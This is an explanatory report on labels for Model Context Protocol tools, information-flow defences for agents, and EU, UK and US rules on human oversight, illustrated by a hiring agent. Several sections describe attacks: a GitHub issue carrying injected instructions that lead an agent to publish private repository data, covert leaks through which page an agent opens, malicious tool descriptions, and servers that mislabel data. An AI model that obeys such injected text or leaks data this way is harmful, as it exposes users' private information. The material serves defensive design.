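In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers suggested five questions to ask of each proposal. SEP-1913's labels on results do well on these questions. SEP-1487 does badly if `trustedHint` means, as its name suggests, that a server vouches for its own tool.

| Question | SEP-1913's labels on results | SEP-1487's `trustedHint` |
|---|---|---|
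| What client behavior does it enable? | The host restricts outgoing calls after the session has read private data | The host skips checks |
| Does it need trust to be useful? | Partly: a "private" label is useful from anyone, but its absence isn't reassuring | Entirely |
| Could `_meta` handle it instead? | For a trial, but ordinary hosts would ignore it | The host's own settings would be a better place |
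| Does it help with combinations of tools? | Yes, this is its main purpose | No |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint if it triggers a prompt, a contract if a company relies on it to prevent leaks | A contract |

A host that already trusts the server doesn't need `trustedHint`, and a host that doesn't trust the server has no reason to believe it.

The maintainer Jonathan Hefner commented on an early draft of what became SEP-1984 that it wasn't clear "how a client would behave differently". Each existing hint informs at least one client decision, such as whether to retry a failed call. A label such as "owned by the finance department" might help an administrator, but an ordinary chat app could do little with it.

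Developers can add their own fields to MCP messages under `_meta`. The maintainers recommend testing an idea there before writing a SEP, and GitHub is doing so. When an "insiders" setting is on, GitHub's MCP server attaches data labels to some results under `_meta.ifc`. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents two labels. Confidentiality is public or private, and integrity, which concerns who could have influenced the data, is trusted or untrusted.

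A change by Gökhan Arkan of GitHub shows how the server combines labels when a search covers several repositories. According to Arkan, issues always count as untrusted because users write them, and the search result takes the strictest confidentiality label of any matching repository. One private repository among twenty public ones therefore makes the whole result private. For single issues, the server omits the label if it can't determine whether the repository is private, so a host should treat a missing label as private.

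GitHub's server supplies the labels, and a separate service enforces them. A host that doesn't recognize `_meta.ifc` ignores it, so SEP-1913 proposes standard fields.

### What the Interest Group has decided

The Tool Annotations Interest Group was formed to consider these proposals together. Its charter dates from April 20, 2026, and Morrow and Reichel, who wrote SEP-1913, lead it. Members also come from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the group makes recommendations, and changes to the specification must still go through the SEP process.

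The charter lists SEP-1862, SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and SEP-2417 (on model preferences for tools) for discussion. This initial list isn't meant to be complete, and it omits the three single-hint proposals. The open questions include whether results should have labels at all and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a richer vocabulary.

The group doesn't appear to have published any decision on these questions. In June 2026, the introductory file in its repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), contained only a title. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft had offered sample code for SEP-1913, which was still waiting for approval in April. Sharma's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* includes categories for health, financial and personal data, as well as the destination of data and the severity of an outcome. The table above has far fewer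 fields, so the proposal's scope doesn't seem settled.

The maintainers had accepted none of the proposed labels by October. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) set out five priority areas. None is named after annotations, though "improved primitives" is broad enough to include them. The next revision is due on March 30, 2027, and according to the Model Context Protocol blog, proposals must be final two and a half months earlier, around mid-January. Any that miss the deadline will have to wait for a later release, the next of which is planned for September 2027.

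### Enforcing labels by tracking data

A host can use labels for more than approval prompts. In information-flow control, a method much older than AI agents, a program tracks labelled data and blocks uses that break a rule. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes how this applies to agents. Every piece of data gets labels for integrity and confidentiality, and anything the agent derives from that data inherits them. If the model summarizes a private email and a public web page together, the summary is private and untrusted. Ordinary code compares the labels with a policy before each action.

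An injected instruction may still mislead the model, but it can't make that code allow an exception. This matters because training models to resist injection hasn't been fully reliable. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses.

CaMeL and FIDES, two influential systems from 2025, both label individual pieces of data but put the check in different places. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes CaMeL as enforcing its rules in a custom Python interpreter that runs the agent's plan. FIDES works in the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next call, and controls which tool outputs enter the planner's memory. If the stranger's email never enters that memory, it can't cause the rest of the session to be marked as untrusted or influence the next call.

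Willison proposed a simpler arrangement with two models. One can call tools but never receives untrusted data, while the other reads untrusted data but can't call tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes this separation by letting a subordinate agent keep its tools and using labels to restrict which calls it can make once it has read something untrusted. In the hotel example, such an agent could read the stranger's email without being able to send a passport number to the stranger's website.

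Ntousakis built SAMOS, which needs no changes to the agent because it checks calls at a gateway between the host and its MCP servers. It labels tools instead of data. Each tool has a high or low confidentiality level for what it reads and another for what it writes, and can also have limits on the files, networks and programs it uses. Ntousakis examined it with a real attack on GitHub's MCP server:

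1. The user asks the agent to address the issues in a public repository.
2. The agent reads the issues, and SAMOS marks the session as low confidentiality. One issue contains instructions to collect information from all the author's repositories and publish it.
3. The agent tries to read a private repository. SAMOS blocks the request, because the session is marked as public.

Without SAMOS, the agent would have gone on to copy private information into the public repository's introductory file.

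This is a single case study, and Ntousakis gives no rate of attacks stopped or tasks completed. The rule in step 3 also looks too strict. A developer might well want an agent to read a public bug report and then look at private code to find the cause. SAMOS would block the agent at the first private file, although nothing leaks until the agent writes to a public place. Blocking only that write would allow more legitimate work. Ntousakis suggests using separate sessions and agents for public and private data, which would help in some cases but not when a task needs both.

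The same GitHub tool can read public and private repositories, so one fixed label can't be right for both. Ntousakis offers two solutions. The tool can return a label with each result, as GitHub's server has begun to do, or its developer can split it into a public and a private version. A split makes the rules easier to check but relies on the agent to choose the correct tool.

Even a well-built system may miss indirect leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES tracks where data goes but not what the data causes the agent to do. For example, an injected instruction might tell an agent to open one web page if a medical test was positive and another if it was negative. Neither address contains the result, so a system that tracks only copied data would not detect the leak, but the attacker could learn the result from which page the agent opened. Each such choice reveals very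 little, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls could reveal a whole document this way.

### Who assigns the labels

In SAMOS, the tool's developer or the administrator who installs the server assigns the labels by hand, and Ntousakis assumes that the tools behave honestly. In GitHub's trial, the server labels its own results. In both cases, even strict enforcement depends on accurate labels. If a server marks a private repository as public, the gateway will let the repository's contents through.

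A benchmark whose designers supply correct labels measures how well a system enforces those labels, but not how it handles missing or false ones. A more realistic test would mislabel some tools, at roughly the rates found on published servers, and count the resulting leaks. It would also report how many ordinary tasks fail, because a system could stop every attack by blocking every call.

Labels on results also do not help against a malicious tool description. *SPA* (2026) warns that such a description can steer the agent's plan before any tool has run.

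gyorgy objects that SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 leave the trust problem where it was, because a server that lies about its tools can lie about its data as well. This is true, but it matters less for some labels than for others. In the hotel session, the mail server is honest and the attacker is a stranger who can write emails but not labels. A host can also assign the most important labels itself. It knows which server is the user's mailbox, and it can treat everything from there as private and untrusted without consulting the server. The server's own labels are then needed only to relax that assumption, for example for a public newsletter.

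### How many labels are enough

The companies that want more labels make a good case that the four existing hints are too few. The maintainers themselves give the example of a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has read private data, but no existing hint identifies private data. Stacklok argues that trustworthy labels would let a company judge the whole set of tools in a session without assuming the worst about each one. A hospital might also need to treat health records differently from staff phone numbers, and a single "private" label can't express that difference.

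The main argument for a small vocabulary is that developers and hosts don't use the current one well. Many developers leave out all four hints, and those who include them disagree about what "destructive" means. With twenty hints, they would have more to leave out and disagree about. Dumbris also says that developers don't add hints because most hosts ignore them, and hosts don't use hints because most servers lack them. A new field that only a few companies need would probably go unused for the same reasons.

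Detecting the trifecta requires only three facts: whether data is private, whether an outsider could have written it, and whether a tool can send data out. The first two belong on results and the third on tools. A standard limited to these would cover the hotel session and most of Willison's examples. A hospital that runs both its hosts and its servers could keep its finer categories in `_meta`. An off-the-shelf chat app wouldn't recognize those categories, but the hospital could enforce them with a gateway between the app and its servers.

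## Legal requirements for human oversight compared with confirmation prompts

A host can run every tool call without asking anyone and still conform to MCP. But some uses of agents are subject to laws that require a person to oversee a system or take part in a decision. Companies may hope an approval prompt is enough to comply. Compliance with EU rules on AI and data protection depends largely on whether that person can judge and change the decision. Compliance with EU payment rules depends more on exactly what the person approved, which software can check much more easily.

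### When an agent system is high-risk

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can qualify if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must pass a third-party assessment. It can also qualify if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

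Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Tool hints are almost irrelevant to this classification. For example, an agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk even if every tool it uses is truthfully labeled `readOnlyHint: true`, while a mail assistant sold only for managing mail isn't, even if it can delete a whole mailbox.

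General-purpose agents are harder to classify. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk rules. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

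The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment, but it never exempts those that profile people. Adding a confirmation prompt isn't enough, because according to the European Commission, a provider can't keep a system out of the category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Splitting the work among several tools isn't enough either, because the draft treats linked components of an agentic system as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

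An organization that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, can also become the system's provider by changing what it is used for. For example, an employer that connects a general-purpose agent to its applicant database and has it reject candidates could become responsible for both designing and carrying out the oversight.

### What the Act requires of overseers, records and staff

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the people in charge must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

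- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't mention approval prompts or require a person to approve every action. It generally requires two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification.

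Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act specifies that the log must identify the people who verified a result. A hiring agent's log could arguably comply without naming the recruiter who clicked "allow", but the employer would then struggle to prove that a qualified person had reviewed anything.

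According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people about its use.

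None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, and many older guides still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market get a grace period that generally lasts until their design changes significantly.

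### What a prompt supplies and what it leaves out

In this table, "protocol hook" means a tool's annotations, the point where a host can hold back a tool call, or a server's request for user input.

| Demand | What a protocol hook supplies | What the host must add | What the deploying organization must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor (Article 14) | Descriptions and hints from the server's developer | Known error rates and a view of the agent's earlier steps | Training, and time to monitor |
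| Resist over-reliance (Article 14) | Nothing | Few enough prompts to read, with no answer filled in | Manageable workloads, and tests of whether reviewers catch errors |
| Interpret output (Article 14) | The call's arguments, or the server's question | The reasons and documents behind the call | Reviewers who know the subject |
| Override or reverse (Article 14) | A chance to refuse the call | A way to correct the agent's conclusion | Authority to disagree, and a procedure for undoing decisions |
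| Stop (Article 14) | A way to decline a pending action | A button that halts the whole agent safely | Someone on duty who is allowed to use it |
| Record events (Article 12) | Messages that the host can log | A log of each call, what the prompt displayed and the answer | Access to any logs held by outside servers |
| Keep logs (Article 26) | Nothing | Storage or export | A retention period of at least six months |
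| Assign competent people (Article 26) | Nothing | Logins that let only those people approve | Names, training, authority and support |
| Inform affected people (Article 26) | Nothing | Nothing specific | A notice to them |

The hooks help most with letting a person override or stop the system, where the person's choice has a direct technical effect. Competence and over-reliance depend on how the organization runs the work, so the hooks help least with those.

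Tool suppliers can also have duties. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with any company whose tools it builds in. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are mostly exempt. MCP makes it easy to connect a server without such an agreement, so a provider of a hiring agent would be wise to prevent users from adding servers.

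### An agent that rejects job applications

Suppose an employer receives 320 applications for one job. An agent scores each application with a read-only tool, proposes 20 people for interview and rejects the rest by calling a second tool:

```json
{
  "name": "reject_application",
  "arguments": {
    "applicationId": "A-2217",
    "template": "standard"
  }
}
```

Before each call, the host asks a recruiter "Reject application A-2217?" The recruiter can allow or refuse it.

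The system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example, and this agent goes further by evaluating each candidate. It profiles people by scoring them, so no exemption applies. The recruiter's click doesn't change the system's classification. In one of the Commission's draft examples, recruiters can override a ranking tool's recommendations, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions.

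Measured against Article 14, the prompt gives the recruiter a way to override the agent. It doesn't help them interpret the output, because an application number doesn't describe the candidate. It also doesn't explain the agent's typical errors, such as undervaluing foreign degrees. Refusing the call stops the rejection email, but the application may stay unresolved unless the recruiter can also move the candidate forward.

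The prompt also comes too late, because the agent effectively decides when it scores the application. A host that skips prompts for read-only tools would run that scoring step without asking. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that a supervisor may see only the final output when the relevant event was an earlier tool call or delegated task. If the recruiter never opened the 300 lower-ranked applications, there would be no rejection call to trigger a prompt.

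If the recruiter notices a fault after 140 rejections and presses the stop button, those 140 people will already have been sent a rejection email, while the other 160 won't get one. A safe design might hold all the emails for a day, so that stopping the agent also stops the emails.

A recruiter who spends six seconds confirming each of 300 rejections finishes in half an hour. Reading each application for four minutes would take 20 hours. An employer that has budgeted half an hour can't plausibly claim that its recruiter weighed each case, and the timestamps in its log would show how little time each one got.

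A better arrangement would have the recruiter review the application before the agent's score becomes a decision. The screen would show the CV, the job criteria and the agent's reasons, and make it as easy to advance a candidate as to reject one. The employer could also have recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. Comparing the two sets of decisions would help reveal the agent's errors and recruiters' over-reliance on it.

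### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

The employer can't wait until December 2027, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

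A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person is involved in the process. In guidelines from 2018, which the European Data Protection Board has endorsed, the EU's data protection authorities say that a company can't avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". For oversight to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

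The leading ruling is the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise escape the rule by dividing the work between them.

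Although the court wasn't considering approval prompts, its reasoning fits the hiring agent well, because the agent's score could be the real decision if recruiters nearly always follow it. High agreement alone wouldn't settle the matter, since careful reviewers of a good system and careless reviewers of a bad one could both have high approval rates. The employer would need other evidence that recruiters examine applications and sometimes change the outcome.

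In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test more directly to Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but it didn't convince the judges that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove what its reviewers did.

Article 22 also allows some fully automated decisions, for example if they are necessary for entering into a contract. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist. The employer must then let candidates obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. For a very large pool, openly using automation and carefully reviewing contested cases may protect candidates better than having a person routinely click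 to confirm thousands of decisions. An employer with 320 applications would find it much harder to argue that automation was necessary.

### Payment approvals tied to an amount and a payee

EU payment law has a more exact rule about approval. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a customer who makes an online payment usually has to prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The directive also requires "dynamic linking", which the accompanying technical standards define in four parts:

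1. The payer is shown the amount and the payee.
2. The payment provider generates an authentication code specific to that amount and payee.
3. The code it accepts must match what the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code.

Suppose a user approves a €389 payment to Example Air. If an agent then changes the amount to €412 or substitutes another payee, the code no longer works and the user has to approve again.

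MCP's closest feature to a record of human approval is the digest that a server can put in `requestState`, which ties an answer to one tool and one set of arguments. But the digest is only recommended, and it doesn't show that a person approved anything. A server can add that evidence by using URL mode to open a web page with its own login. The signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol come closest overall, since they tie a user's signature to a particular purchase.

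Payment law also has an equivalent of allow lists. A bank may skip the second factor for some payments up to €30, within limits on their total or number, and for payments to payees on the customer's trusted list. The customer must authenticate fully to create or change that list. Hosts could copy this rule by requiring a login before anyone sets a sensitive tool to "always allow".

Under the directive, if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card or app still isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. An "accept" in an MCP message deserves at least as much doubt, because a program can produce one as easily as a person can.

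Dynamic linking works because the amount and payee are most of what a payer needs to know. A recruiter can learn almost nothing about a candidate from an application number. Tying the approval to application A-2217, or even to a hash of the candidate's CV, would prove which file the recruiter rejected but not that they had read it. In hiring, a host could use such a link to stop an agent from reusing an approval, but it would still need a way to support the recruiter's judgment.

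### Human review in California and the UK

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to help review treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An approval prompt answered by an office clerk would not comply, so the host would have to send the decision to someone with the right license.

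California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, in effect since January 2026, are broader and cover hiring. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply. If the technology replaces human decision-making, the business must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees only the prompt "Reject application A-2217?" couldn't do that analysis, even if they had the authority.

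The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has put a similar test into statute. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it.

### Standards and guidance for agents

The AI Act's technical standards could eventually specify what counts as adequate oversight. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A separate draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

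*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that this draft must address two risks particular to agents, one of which is that language models learn from many examples of people and AI systems evading oversight. The paper also reads Article 14 as requiring a separate decision about what kind of oversight each action needs, and says that no existing enforcement software does this. Some hosts, such as Claude Code and Codex, partly do so. They can assess individual calls and involve a person in some of them, but they look for problems like data theft and destructive commands, and aren't designed to detect when a harmless-looking email unfairly ends someone's job application.

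Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary guide from January 2026, advises organizations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's actions. The approval hooks in agent protocols fit this advice, but the organization still has to choose the checkpoints and the people who approve.

### Evidence of oversight or a substitute for it

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues for hooks. It describes software that pauses an agent before a high-risk action, shows the relevant history to a responsible person and logs their decision, and calls this a direct implementation of Article 14. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists manual override and audit trails among the ways to verify compliance, and a host could use approval hooks for both. Documentation is currently weak. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,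 reports that companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough, but a log of actual decisions would be better evidence.

The same paper that calls the pause a direct implementation also warns that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". But this may not satisfy even the letter, which requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. If reviewers miss most harmful actions, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, a provider would have trouble showing that its prompts meet that requirement.

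Prompts can also shift responsibility to someone who can't exercise it. An employer facing a discrimination complaint could point out that a recruiter approved every rejection, even though it gave the recruiter only six seconds and an application number for each one. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert criticizes the belief that a human reviewer is a panacea. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the person in the loop "needs a real job".

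*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes doing more of the oversight before the agent starts, since reacting to an agent's actions has structural limits. It maps this approach to the abilities listed in Article 14. For the hiring agent, a person could set the criteria, rule out factors such as gaps in employment, and forbid rejections without a full review. This would use the reviewer's time better than 300 prompts, but it can't replace individual review under the GDPR, because a person who only sets the criteria hasn't considered any particular candidate.

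An employer can test whether its prompts amount to real oversight by inserting a few fictitious, well-qualified applicants, setting the agent to reject them, and counting how many of those rejections the recruiters overturn. If they overturn nine out of ten, the approval log is reasonable evidence of human review, but if they overturn only one, it is mainly a record of unchecked approvals.
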